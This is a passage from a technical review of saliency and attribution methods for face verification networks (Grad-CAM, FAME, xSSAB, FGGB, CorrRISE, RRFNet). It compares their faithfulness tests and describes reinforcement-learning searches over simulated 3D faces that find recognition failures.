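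The same experiment illustrates another problem with Grad-CAM, which enlarges its map as if each grid position described the pixels directly beneath it. Cutting off nine of the feature map's 14 rows (64%) removed only 24% of the photograph, because the remaining rows also depended on pixels well below their own position. In a 112-pixel face crop, each of the 49 grid positions corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, but its activations may depend on a much larger area.

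Zhang and Günther used FAME to find out which pixels each position draws on in face networks. They chose a single position $k$ in the feature map and searched for the change to the photograph that pushes its activations $a[k]$ to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \|a[k]\|_1$$

The pixels that changed most are the ones that can influence that position in the grid. In a network with 34 layers, each position depended mainly on a fixed local area. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, the areas grew and shifted, and positions along the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. If Grad-CAM highlights one of these top positions, the enlarged map will mark the forehead or hair, even though the information came from around the nose.

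The evidence consists of pictures without measurements, and a search with no limit on the size of the changes may find pixels that can affect a position when changed a lot but have little effect in an ordinary photograph. A preference for the centre is still plausible, because that part of the face is very informative. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only the central 56 × 56 pixels of each 112 × 112 crop. It averaged 94.4% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 95.1% for a network trained on the whole crop. A deep network can therefore gain a lot by gathering central information at many positions, although this experiment doesn't show that networks trained on whole faces do so.

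### Gradients carried back to the pixels

The misalignment disappears if the calculation continues past the feature map to the photograph. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called xSSAB. The method scales both embeddings to length one and multiplies them number by number, which gives 512 products $v_k$ that add up to the similarity score. For a match at threshold $\theta$, the products must average at least $\theta/512$, or about 0.00055 at the ArcFace threshold of 0.28. Products above this value count as arguments for a match, and those below it as arguments against.

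For each of the two groups, xSSAB computes the gradient of the summed products with respect to the pixels and takes its absolute value. It then subtracts the map of arguments against a match from the map of arguments for a match and lightly blurs the result. Each explanation requires one forward and one backward pass per image and takes 0.24 seconds. xFace, which systematically covers parts of both images, makes 2,260 forward passes and takes about 12 seconds.

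To test the maps, Huber and colleagues created errors with a known cause. They pasted 27 small patches from a different person's face into one image of each genuine pair. For each impostor pair, they pasted patches from one image into the other. With ArcFace, this raised missed matches from 0.5% to 60.6% and false matches from 0.5% to 66.0%. They then restored the original pixels in the order given by each map, so a good map would remove the errors quickly. On a summary score for the remaining missed matches, where lower is better, xSSAB scored 12.6, random order 17.0, and the three versions of xFace between 5.3 and 7.8. xSSAB, the faster method, found some of the pasted regions but clearly fewer than xFace.

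An independent test was less favourable. Ozturk and colleagues started with an empty image, added back the pixels that xSSAB ranked highest, and measured how fast the similarity score recovered. On a standard collection of photographs, xSSAB scored 0.660 and random maps scored 0.658. xSSAB did better when they removed pixels instead, scoring 0.481 against 0.658 on a measure where lower is better. A likely reason is that gradient maps tend to pick out scattered points, which can damage a face when removed but don't form anything that looks like a face when added to a blank image.

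The raw gradient is also unreliable, because it can change sharply between nearly identical images. A number in the embedding may contribute heavily to the score but have a gradient close to zero at that particular image. FGGB, or feature-guided gradient backpropagation, tries to avoid this. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, compute a separate gradient map for each of the embedding's 512 numbers and scale all the maps to the same overall size. They then add them up, weighting each by how far its product exceeds or falls short of the threshold share:

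$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{512} \frac{|G_k|}{\|G_k\|} \Big(v_k - \frac{\theta}{512}\Big)$$

Here $G_k$ is the gradient of the $k$-th number with respect to the pixels. Positive values of $S$ mark similar regions and negative values mark dissimilar ones. The size of a gradient no longer affects how much weight its map gets.

The products $v_k$ add up to the similarity score, so the 512 weights add up to $s - \theta$. For a pair with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.28, the total is 0.32, and since the gradient maps overlap, positive values will tend to cover most of the face. For a pair well below the threshold, negative values will tend to cover most of it. This may explain two findings that seem to conflict. In tests by Lu and colleagues, FGGB usually marked dissimilar regions better than competing methods did, and their examples show pairs of different people. Zhang and Günther found that, for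 pairs of the same person, FGGB's dissimilar regions were largely missing, which they attributed to the threshold.

### Random masks

CorrRISE doesn't use gradients at all, so it works with black-box access. The same team introduced it in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi). It generates 500 random masks, each of which darkens ten squares of 30 × 30 pixels, and applies them one at a time to one of the two photographs. For every mask $M_n$, it records the similarity score $s_n$ between the masked photograph and the other, unmasked one. The map value at pixel $(i,j)$ is the correlation, over all 500 masks, between the mask's value there and the score:

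$$S_{ij} = \text{corr}_n\big(M_n[i,j],\; s_n\big)$$

A pixel belongs to a similar region if the score tends to fall when the pixel is dark, which is a positive correlation, and to a dissimilar region if the score tends to rise.

The method's settings limit it in two ways. Ten squares can cover up to 72% of a 112 × 112 crop, so the scores come from heavily obscured faces, and squares of this size can't isolate a small feature. The masks are also a random sample, and with 500 of them, a pixel that has no effect will still typically show a correlation of about 0.045, positive or negative. Chance may therefore explain some of the background regions that CorrRISE marks as dissimilar and that Zhang and Günther criticise as errors. Other dissimilar regions have an obvious cause. In its developers' examples, CorrRISE marked surgical masks and hats on people whom the network had still matched correctly.

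### How the methods compare

Zhang and Günther compared the maps of similar regions on three collections of photographs. AR Face includes people wearing sunglasses or scarves, SCface has surveillance images taken at three distances, and CFP pairs frontal photographs with other frontal ones or with profiles. They used three networks, with 18, 50 and 101 layers, all trained with AdaFace, a method related to ArcFace.

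They scored the maps with deletion and insertion tests, which Lu and colleagues had adapted to face verification. The soundness of these tests is open to question. In the deletion test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from one image of each pair in steps of 10% and measured how often the network still made the right decision. The deletion score is the average accuracy across these steps, so a good map gives a low score. In the insertion test, they added the highest-ranked pixels to an empty image, and a good map gives a high score.

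The table shows deletion and insertion scores, in that order, for the 101-layer network. The last column gives the time needed to explain 700 pairs from CFP.

| Method | Sunglasses (AR Face) | Farthest camera (SCface) | Frontal and frontal (CFP) | Frontal and profile (CFP) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | 56.1 / 92.1 | 52.7 / 60.2 | 65.7 / 96.7 | 55.8 / 96.2 | 2,116 |
| CorrRISE | 58.4 / 91.2 | 51.4 / 58.8 | 86.5 / 96.8 | 56.3 / 96.1 | 7,426 |
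| FGGB | 58.1 / 83.7 | 52.2 / 57.9 | 69.1 / 91.4 | 58.7 / 90.9 | 9,559 |
| Element-wise Grad-CAM | 60.4 / 90.1 | 52.4 / 59.5 | 70.2 / 96.7 | 59.3 / 94.4 | 456 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 / 77.9 | 54.5 / 54.4 | 86.4 / 91.9 | 74.9 / 85.2 | 366 |

On frontal and profile pairs, FAME and CorrRISE score about as well as these tests allow. The network is right 99.86% of the time on the intact images, and guessing would give about 50%. Even if accuracy fell to 50% once the first tenth of the pixels was removed, the deletion score would be about 52.5. If accuracy recovered fully once the first tenth was restored, the insertion score would be about 97.4. The two methods differ by only 0.5 and 0.1 points, too little to favor either, especially as CorrRISE's masks are random. Accuracy recovers slightly faster with CorrRISE when only a few pixels have been restored, but FAME does better as more are added.

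FAME has a much clearer advantage over CorrRISE on pairs of frontal photographs, where its deletion score is 21 points lower. The two insertion scores are nearly equal, so both methods find enough of the face for the network to recognise it. But removing CorrRISE's highest-ranked pixels must leave other regions that are also enough for a match.

The scores also help to separate the effects of Grad-CAM's two faults, which are averaging the gradients and assuming that each position in the feature map describes the pixels beneath it. Element-wise Grad-CAM corrects only the first, by giving each position its own weight. On frontal and profile pairs, this closes about four fifths of the gap between Grad-CAM and FAME on both tests. Averaging therefore seems to cause most of the gap, even in the deepest network, and misalignment can account for at most the remaining fifth. The finding that deep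 networks draw on the centre of the face is a reason to distrust the exact position of a highlight, but maps based on feature-map activations can still be useful.

FAME had the best or joint best score in seven of eight test conditions with the deepest network, on deletion and on insertion. With the smallest network, it led on deletion in only four. It was most consistently weak on the farthest surveillance camera, where all the other methods except Grad-CAM had better deletion scores on all three networks. Those photographs are so poor that accuracy is low to begin with, which leaves little room for any map to score much better than the others. Zhang and Günther don't report scores for other blur widths, so it is unclear how much of FAME's advantage depends on that setting. A wide blur joins scattered pixels into continuous regions, which may help in the insertion test.

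At about three seconds per pair, FAME is practical for studying individual errors but slow for a large collection. Element-wise Grad-CAM takes about a fifth of the time and loses only a few points in most conditions. FGGB's time is harder to interpret because Zhang and Günther had to write their own implementation of the method. FGGB needs 512 backward passes per image, about as many as FAME's 500 steps, so much of the difference in speed may come from the implementation rather than the method.

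## Whether the maps are right, and whether they hold for other images and models

FAME's good deletion and insertion scores mean little if the tests are unsound, and researchers have no known correct maps to check the tests against. In object recognition, a person can draw a box around the dog in a photograph, although *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that the network may have used evidence outside the box, for example in the grass. Face recognition lacks even this imperfect reference, because nobody can label the pixels that carry a person's identity. Every test of a face map therefore uses some substitute for the correct map.

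### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion tests check whether hiding a map's highest-ranked pixels quickly damages recognition and whether showing only those pixels quickly restores it, as should happen if the map is right. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) proposes a version in which the deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixel, fills the gap with the image's mean value, recomputes the similarity score, and repeats until the score falls below the threshold. The map's score is the share of pixels removed. On a crop of 12,544 pixels, a map scores 0.05 if removing 627 pixels breaks the match, and 0.20 if it takes 2,509. The insertion test starts from a plain image and adds pixels until the similarity score rises above the threshold.

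Zhang and Günther instead average the accuracy over fixed steps. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extends the tests to identification. It averages the probe's maps over the most similar gallery images, removes pixels from the probe, and measures how often the network still finds the right person.

The usual objection is that a face with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the score may come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar patch. Face networks do react to such patches. The decoder of Križaj and colleagues drew glasses where a block covered the eyes, and grid lines probably made VGG-Face rate different people as more alike. Lu and Ebrahimi acknowledge that removing pixels changes the distribution of the images, so they fill the gaps with the mean value. This avoids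 black patches, but a flat patch in the middle of a face is still unusual.

A deletion test cannot separate good maps from bad ones if recognition collapses at the first step whichever pixels are removed. This apparently happened in one of Zhang and Günther's own test conditions. On the AR Face photographs without sunglasses or scarves, all five methods had deletion scores between 50.60 and 50.64 with the 101-layer network, almost exactly what guessing would give. Grad-CAM did as well as FAME there, although it was far behind in most other conditions.

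*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reviews two remedies. One is to retrain the network on images with the top-ranked pixels removed, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. In that test, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. But the retrained network may learn to use information that the original ignored. The other, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills the gaps with more natural values. Zhang and Günther used ROAD on photographs of objects, with a higher score meaning that performance fell faster. With 10% of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27. With 50% removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 to 2.17. Even with more natural filling, then, the ranking of methods depends on how much of the image the tester removes.

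### Why the tests disagree

The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that deletion, insertion, ROAD and retraining usually rank the same methods differently. Unnatural images are one reason. Another is that the tests ask different questions, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make precise. Let $R$ be the region that a map marks, $s(x^R)$ the score when only that region is visible, and $s(x^{\setminus R})$ the score when only that region is missing. Two common criteria are

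$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good map should have low sufficiency, meaning that the score barely changes when only the marked region is kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls when that region is removed. Insertion is close to sufficiency, and deletion is close to comprehensiveness.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a genuine pair scores 0.60. One map marks a single eye, which scores 0.45 on its own, but removing it only lowers the score to 0.50 because the other eye supplies much the same information. A second map marks points scattered over the face, which score only 0.10 on their own, but removing them lowers the score to 0.20. The first map is better on sufficiency (a drop of 0.15 against 0.50) and the second on comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.40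 against 0.10). Similarly, in Zhang and Günther's comparison, FGGB beat element-wise Grad-CAM on deletion but lost to it on insertion for people in sunglasses.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion is correct in general. Whoever runs a test has to decide what the map claims about the network, which altered images are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Someone investigating a false match may find it more useful to ask which regions would break the match if they were missing, while someone deciding how much of a face a camera must capture may need to know which regions are enough for a match.

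Other checks avoid some of these problems but test less. Lu and Ebrahimi compared maps from a trained network with maps from a network whose weights were random. If a method's maps look the same in both cases, they can't be showing what the network learned, but a method can pass this check and still produce wrong maps. *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) divides the face into 13 or 30 named regions, removes a relevant region from both photographs, and records the change in similarity. People can put the results into words, such as "the eyes made these faces more alike". But both photographs then share an identical blank patch, which could itself raise the measured similarity. People in the same study preferred explanations that used named regions to pixel heat maps. That is useful for designing a display, but people can easily prefer a plausible explanation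 to a correct one.

### Building the answer into the images

If researchers alter part of a face themselves, they know where the change is. Huber and colleagues did this by pasting patches onto faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They chose LFW because networks make almost no mistakes on it, so nearly all the new errors must come from the patches. However, 27 patches of 16 × 16 pixels can cover up to 55% of a crop, so a map can hit many of them by luck. The patches' hard edges are another unnatural feature that the network may react to.

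*Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) introduced a more careful version, called the inpainting game. The researchers took 561 photographs of 95 people and fitted a 3D model to each face to locate eight regions, such as the nose, the mouth or the eyebrows. An image generator then erased one region at a time and filled it with a plausible alternative. The result is a double that differs from the original in only one region, such as the nose. If a network classifies the original and that double as different people, the changed nose must be the reason.

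Most of the doubles weren't different enough to use in the test. A case counted only if the network matched the original probe to the original person and the altered probe to the double, both at a threshold where it accepted one in 10,000 impostor pairs. For a network with 101 layers, 543 of 3,648 cases passed (about 15%). This selection makes the known answer trustworthy, but limits the test to regions that were decisive for that network.

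The game then proceeds as follows:

1. The attribution method receives the probe, another photograph of the same person, and an altered photograph that shows the double. It produces a map of the regions in the probe that favour the real person over the double.
2. The researchers take the pixels that the map ranks highest and replace them with pixels from an altered version of the probe, which the method has not seen.
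3. They check whether the network now matches the blended face to the double. A good map flips the identity while marking few pixels outside the altered region.

The researchers didn't measure how well the map overlaps with the altered region because some pixels in a new nose may be irrelevant to the network, and a method shouldn't be penalized for leaving them out. Blending also avoids blank patches, since both sources of pixels look like faces. It can still create seams, and the network may respond to subtle traces of the image generator as well as to the shape of the new nose.

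The best method on the 101-layer network was DISE, which covers two small spots of the face at a time and samples more often from places that a backward pass through the network suggests are important. When the maps could mark 1% of the pixels outside the altered region, DISE flipped 43.8% of the cases. Subtree EBP, the other new method, which traces activity back from the neurons that most affect the comparison, flipped 27.4%. Three earlier methods flipped between 13% and 17%. At 5%, the two new methods were almost level, at 81.6% and 79.2%. On LightCNN, a shallower network, subtree EBP did better at both settings. DISE's lead may be slightly inflated, because Williford and colleagues chose to cover the spots with a blurred image after finding that it worked better than grey in this same game.

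At the 1% allowance, DISE flipped 72.3% of the eyebrow cases on the 101-layer network and subtree EBP flipped only 6.5%, but at 5% both flipped more than 94%. Subtree EBP evidently finds the right area but marks the eyes along with the eyebrows. Williford and colleagues attribute this to the network, which doesn't seem to represent the two separately. DISE can separate them because it covers parts of the image directly.

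Forensic examiners compare scars, moles and blemishes as well as the overall shape of a face. In the maps that Williford and colleagues inspected, the networks concentrated on the eyes, nose, brow and mouth, and the researchers saw no evidence that they used such marks. But the maps were made with excitation backpropagation and its variants, including subtree EBP. If that method can't separate an eyebrow from an eye, it would probably miss a mole a few pixels wide. The researchers also judged the maps by eye, and such judgements vary. In one caption they describe the features that distinguish a person as "inconsistent", while in another, for a larger set of pictures made in the same way, they describe the maps as "remarkably consistent". Painting out a mole and measuring the change in score would test directly whether a network uses it.

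### One mask for all of a person's photographs

A map that is right for one pair of photographs can fail to hold for another. Williford and colleagues noticed that their maps changed with the pose of the probe and with the other person in the comparison. In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps hold across a person's photographs. They averaged the maps from all pairs of a person's photographs, took the highest-ranked pixels, and covered the same positions in every photograph of that person. At their usual setting of 1%, a mask covers about 125 pixels of a 112 × 112 crop. Their accuracy measure appears to count only genuine pairs, so it can fall to zero.

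The test covered seven networks and three collections: LFW, a version of it with large age gaps (CALFW), and another with large differences in pose (CPLFW). Two networks were FaceNet models, three were IResNets of different depths trained on real photographs, and two were IResNets trained on computer-generated faces. The five methods included Grad-CAM, CorrRISE and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps only the positive gradients and weights them by position before combining them, so a filter's helpful and harmful effects no longer cancel out.

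Masking 1% of the pixels, chosen by Grad-CAM++, cut one FaceNet model's accuracy on LFW from 96.5% to 54.9%. The accuracy of the IResNets trained on real photographs barely changed under most settings. With Grad-CAM applied to the last convolutional layer, they lost at most half a percentage point even when the mask covered 5% of the image. But their accuracy fell to between 42% and 45% under Grad-CAM++ with the most damaging choice of layer and loss function. The two networks trained on generated faces stayed above 92%.

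The numbers below are average accuracies under 1% black masks, with the selected layers and loss functions. Lower accuracy means the masked pixels mattered more.

| Method | LFW | CALFW | CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2 | 48.5 | 37.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.1 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| S-RISE | 94.5 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| CorrRISE | 95.4 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| LayerCAM | 95.8 | 84.7 | 81.2 |

The comparison gives the gradient methods an advantage because the team tried many layers and several loss functions for them and kept those that did the most damage. To save computing time, it ran S-RISE and CorrRISE with their published settings. But Grad-CAM++ was already well ahead on the last layer with the standard loss, so tuning doesn't fully explain the gap.

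Three patterns in the results are harder to explain if the masks isolate a few critical pixels. First, larger masks lowered accuracy hardly any further. For the FaceNet model above, accuracy was 54.9% with 1% masked and 54.0% with 5% masked. Second, the effect depended on what filled the masked area. Averaged over the seven networks, accuracy with Grad-CAM++ masks on the last layer was about 77% for black, white, random or mean-coloured pixels, but 96.6% for blurred ones, which is no loss. Third, when the team used masks made with one network to test another, the result depended almost entirely on the network used to make the mask.

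One possible explanation is that some masks were much larger than intended. If a map is nearly flat, many pixels share the highest value, and a rule that masks every pixel at or above the cutoff could cover most of the face, whatever the nominal percentage. Any network would then fail if the mask were black, but might still recognise the face if it were only mildly blurred. A count of the covered pixels would settle this conjecture, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues don't report one, so the size of the Grad-CAM++ effect is uncertain.

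The results for S-RISE and CorrRISE look closer to what one would expect, because larger masks lower accuracy more. On the same FaceNet model, S-RISE masks lowered accuracy to 90.3% at a mask size of 1% and 67.2% at 5%, while CorrRISE masks lowered it to 95.5% and 84.8%. CorrRISE had done better than S-RISE in earlier tests on single pairs, so the best method for explaining one pair is not necessarily the best for describing a person.

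### Grad-CAM++ and the case for FAME

Zhang and Günther found CorrRISE usually far better than Grad-CAM, while *Faces in Focus* found Grad-CAM clearly better. Zhang and Günther also call maps based on activations unreliable, which seems to conflict with the preference for Grad-CAM++, but they didn't test Grad-CAM++, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues didn't test FAME.

The choices that Shanklin and colleagues describe can explain this. Zhang and Günther use a map to describe one pair, and test it on that pair by removing between a tenth and all of the pixels. Borsukiewicz and colleagues use a map to describe a person, and test it with a mask of 125 pixels, a tenth of Zhang and Günther's smallest step. A finely detailed map that is right for one photograph may blur away when averaged over many poses, while a coarse map may keep its peak in the same place. CorrRISE's large squares could add to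 the problem, since they are poorly suited to choosing the best 125 pixels.

The networks differed too. In the early experiments of *Faces in Focus*, Grad-CAM masks caused large drops in accuracy only in the two FaceNet models. Zhang and Günther tested only IResNets trained with AdaFace. Grad-CAM's averaging does the most harm in networks like these, which keep the positions of the feature map separate. Grad-CAM suits FaceNet better because FaceNet's standard design averages over positions before it produces the embedding.

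As part of their case against activation maps, Zhang and Günther also showed that a position in the feature map can depend on pixels far from where the enlarged map puts it. A large drop in accuracy after masking doesn't refute this, because a misplaced mask can still cover something important. Grad-CAM++ still enlarges a coarse grid and gives each filter a single weight. It may be good at finding areas whose loss hurts recognition across many photographs, but a poor guide to which detail in one photograph produced a match.

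### Whether networks use the same regions

Borsukiewicz and colleagues transferred masks between networks and concluded that critical regions carry over. On CPLFW, Grad-CAM++ masks made with the FaceNet model that had lost the most accuracy reduced the accuracy of all seven networks to between 4% and 15%. Masks made with the two networks trained on generated faces left accuracy between 76% and 94%, and the figures for those two networks were almost identical. These two networks had therefore withstood their own masks because their maps missed the regions that mattered, not because the networks were robust. However, if some masks covered most of the face, the low accuracies would be weak evidence of shared regions.

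*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives better evidence for transfer. They made maps of 1,000 people with nine networks, using a form of LayerCAM that they call LEAM. They then masked 1% of the pixels according to one network's maps and measured the drop in similarity on all nine. The drop averaged 0.115, compared with 0.029 for random pixels. Here it grew steadily with the size of the mask, reaching 0.264 at 5%. The maps did transfer, but only partially, since the drop was largest on the network that had made them, followed by another network of the same design.

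A drop of 0.115 often won't change a decision. Genuine pairs in this study had an average similarity of about 0.47, so the drop would leave an average pair at about 0.355, still a match at the ArcFace threshold of 0.28. This may be why LayerCAM, the method behind LEAM, had almost no effect on accuracy in *Faces in Focus*. The team concluded in that paper that a fall in similarity is not enough to show that a region matters for recognition.

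The 2025 study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues also reports large differences between people. The researchers scaled each map so that its values added up to 1, and measured the overlap between two maps $P$ and $Q$ as

$$BC(P, Q) = \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no pixels in common. Their tables give averages between 0.20 and 0.57 for two photographs of the same person, depending on the network and layer, and between 0.04 and 0.13 for photographs of different people.

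Some of this gap may have little to do with how the network recognises people. The researchers describe aligning each person's photographs with one another but don't mention aligning different people's faces. Because the maps keep only the top 1% of pixels, a shift of a few pixels can erase the overlap. The gap also appears in a second measure that tolerates small shifts, so misalignment probably doesn't explain all of it. Accessories also contribute. Among ten people the study describes in detail, glasses accounted for 15% of the top pixels for one and none for four others. The pattern also varies across photographs of the same person. For one individual, the nose's share of the top pixels ranged from 4% to 44%.

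The same study found that the networks resemble one another when all their examined layers are combined. The nose accounted for 19% to 30% of the top pixels in every network, although individual layers differed widely. By contrast, Li and Shao (2025) conclude in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* that each network has its own decisive features. They base this on example pictures of gradients in one middle layer of each network.

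These findings are compatible because they measure different things. A mask that transfers shows that a region matters to both networks, but it may matter more to one than to the other. One network may respond most strongly to the eyes and another to the nose, yet covering the nose may lower the similarity score in both. Gradients in one middle layer show how the score responds at one stage of the calculation, and two networks may reach a similar result through different intermediate steps. A map from one network is a reasonable first guess about another, especially one of the same design, but it doesn't establish which region the second network relied on for a particular match.

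### Networks built from small patches

All these tests try to check an explanation made after the network has produced its score. Ozturk and colleagues instead change the network so that its score is a sum of local comparisons. Their network, RRFNet, cuts each 112 × 112 crop into overlapping patches and processes every patch on its own. The embedding of the face is the average of the patch embeddings $f_i$, so the similarity of faces $A$ and $B$ becomes

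$$s(A, B) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j f_i^A \cdot f_j^B}{\big\|\sum_i f_i^A\big\|\,\big\|\sum_j f_j^B\big\|}$$

Each term in the numerator compares one patch of the first face with one patch of the second. With 33 patches of 28 × 28 pixels per face, there are 1,089 terms. A researcher can read off how much each patch added to the score. The network processes each patch separately, so its output for a patch contains no information from the rest of the image.

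Comparing every patch in one photograph with every patch in the other matters when the head is turned in one of them. On LFW, 46% of patches in genuine pairs had their best match at the same position in the other photograph, but only 20% did on a collection that pairs frontal faces with profiles. An earlier version that compared only patches at the same position was noticeably less accurate on such pairs.

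A network given only small pieces of a face can recognise faces about as well as ArcFace. Over seven collections, the version with 28 × 28 patches averaged 95.07%, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace, and a version with five patches of 56 × 56 pixels averaged 95.46%. Training with 40% of the patches masked raised the five-patch version's average to 95.69%. Such training might also make deletion tests fairer, since the network would already have been trained on incomplete faces.

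Ozturk and colleagues nevertheless judged the explanations with ordinary deletion and insertion tests, measuring similarity instead of accuracy. On LFW, RRFNet with small patches scored 0.199 on deletion and 0.822 on insertion, and took 0.29 seconds per pair on an ordinary processor. xFace, applied to ArcFace, scored 0.282 and 0.787 and took 61 seconds. But the scores come from different networks, and some networks lose similarity faster than others no matter what is removed. The researchers report scores for random maps on ArcFace but not on RRFNet, so it is unclear how much of RRFNet's advantage comes from better explanations.

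The sum is exact, but it can't be used to predict the effect of removing a patch, because removal also changes the lengths in the denominator. It doesn't show what the network found inside a patch either. A patch of 28 × 28 pixels can contain an eye and part of a glasses frame, and the sum gives a single contribution for both. The larger patches, which give the best accuracy, each cover a quarter of the crop. The design can't be used to explain an existing network, since it requires training a new one and explains only that network's decisions. Training the version with small patches took 81 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 17 for ArcFace.

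## Searching simulated faces for conditions under which a network fails

Researchers can use a 3D face simulator to test properties that an attribution map can't separate. The simulator renders an image of a head from numbers that set its shape, skin texture, expression, pose and lighting. Two images with the same shape and texture show the same person by construction, so the researcher always knows the correct answer.

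With 62 parameters and ten settings for each, a simulator would produce $10^{62}$ faces, too many to test. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues therefore trained a program to search for simulated people whom a network fails to recognise (*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, 2021). The simulated faces are less realistic than those from the image generators that researchers use to edit attributes such as age, but every parameter has a known value.

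### How the search works

Ruiz and colleagues combined FLAME, a model of head shape based on 3,800 3D scans, with a separate model of skin texture. Let $\rho$ be the full list of parameters, $C$ the set of allowed values and $q$ the simulator. The aim is to find the parameters that maximise the expected loss of the network $f$:

$$\max_{\rho \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q(x,y\mid\rho)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

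Here $x$ is a pair of rendered images, $y$ is the correct answer, and $L$ measures how wrong the network is. In these experiments every pair is genuine, so the loss is high when the similarity score is low. The search stops at the first pair that scores below the threshold, so it doesn't need to find the true maximum.

Both images change together, unlike in most pixel searches, because a change to the face, such as a longer nose, appears in both the frontal view and the profile. The perturbation budget is the allowed range of each parameter. For shape and texture, that range is two standard deviations either side of the average.

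The team assumed that they could not compute gradients through the simulator, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things at random and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The program draws faces from a policy, a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters with a fixed spread and an average $\mu$ that it learns. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw $K$ lists of parameters, $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$, from the policy.
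2. Render a pair of images for each list and compute the similarity scores.
3. If any score is below the threshold, stop and return that face.
4. Otherwise, give each face a reward $R_k$, which is higher the worse the network did, and update the policy.

For a policy of this kind, the update is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - \beta)\,\frac{\rho_k - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma^2$ is the policy's variance (0.05) and $\beta$ is a baseline, such as the average reward. Suppose the program tries one face with a jaw parameter 0.2 above $\mu$, which scores 0.50, and another 0.1 below $\mu$, which scores 0.60. The face that scored 0.50 earns more than the baseline, so $\mu$ moves towards it. The other earns less, so $\mu$ moves away from it. Both changes raise the jaw parameter. The method uses only the scores, so it also works with black-box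 access.

### Weaknesses planted in the training data

A failure on simulated faces helps diagnose a network only if the network has the same weakness on photographs. To check whether simulated faces can reveal such a weakness, Ruiz and colleagues created one on purpose. They trained one network on all of CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 491,000 photographs. They trained two others on the same collection, leaving out heads turned more than about 45 degrees to the left for one network and to the right for the other. All three networks then compared frontal images of 25 simulated people with images of the same people at angles from one full profile to the other.

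The weakness appeared where the team had introduced it. The table gives the area between each weakened network's similarity curve and that of the network trained on all the data. A larger area means a greater difference in similarity. Negative and positive angles are turns to opposite sides.

| Faces missing from training | Far negative angles | Middle angles | Far positive angles |
|---|---|---|---|
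| Far negative angles | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Far positive angles | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

At a full negative profile, the network trained without such faces scored 0.18 lower than the unrestricted network, while the one trained without faces turned the opposite way scored only 0.01 lower. With thresholds around 0.3, a drop of 0.18 could turn many matches into misses.

This is the strongest evidence that simulated faces can diagnose a network trained on photographs, because the researchers knew the cause in advance and the largest effect appeared on the expected side. But the network trained without far negative angles also lost more than half as much on the positive side as on the negative side, so someone who didn't know its training data might have concluded that it was poor at profiles in general.

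The experiment also doesn't validate the search itself, since it only swept through the head angles in order, and the team didn't measure how the weakened networks performed on real photographs of turned heads. An earlier paper by Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017), *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, partly fills this gap. They trained networks to name 30 simulated people, left some head angles out of the training images, and measured recognition at every angle. Networks trained only on faces within 45 degrees of frontal did much worse beyond that range. Recognition also fell sharply beyond 45 degrees for networks trained on photographs of 30 real people, taken from the front and at 45 degrees to either side. Gaps in training data thus seem to have similar effects on simulated and real faces, although neither study tested the same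 network on both.

A simulator can also help rule out a suspected weakness. When Kortylewski and colleagues trained networks on frontal faces lit only from one side, the networks still recognised 94% to 96% of faces lit from the full range of directions. Their renderer didn't produce hard shadows, so the lighting was easier to handle than in a photograph. But a network trained on real photographs lit from one side also did very well when the light came from the other side.

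### How often the search succeeds

Ruiz and colleagues then ran the search on networks trained on the whole collection. The first was an ArcFace network with 99.1% accuracy on LFW. It had to match a frontal image with a profile of the same simulated person, and the search could vary 15 shape and 15 texture parameters. The network matched 99 of 100 randomly drawn people, but its reported accuracy fell to 36% under the search.

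These percentages count different things. The 99% is the share of single random faces that the network got right. The 36% is the share of searches that found no failure in up to 200 steps. If a network fails on 1% of random faces, the chance of at least one failure among 200 of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

so random sampling with a similar allowance might have succeeded more often than the search, which found a failure in 64 of 100 runs. The 1% rests on a single failure and could easily be too high. But the true rate would have to be below about 0.5% for the search to come out ahead.

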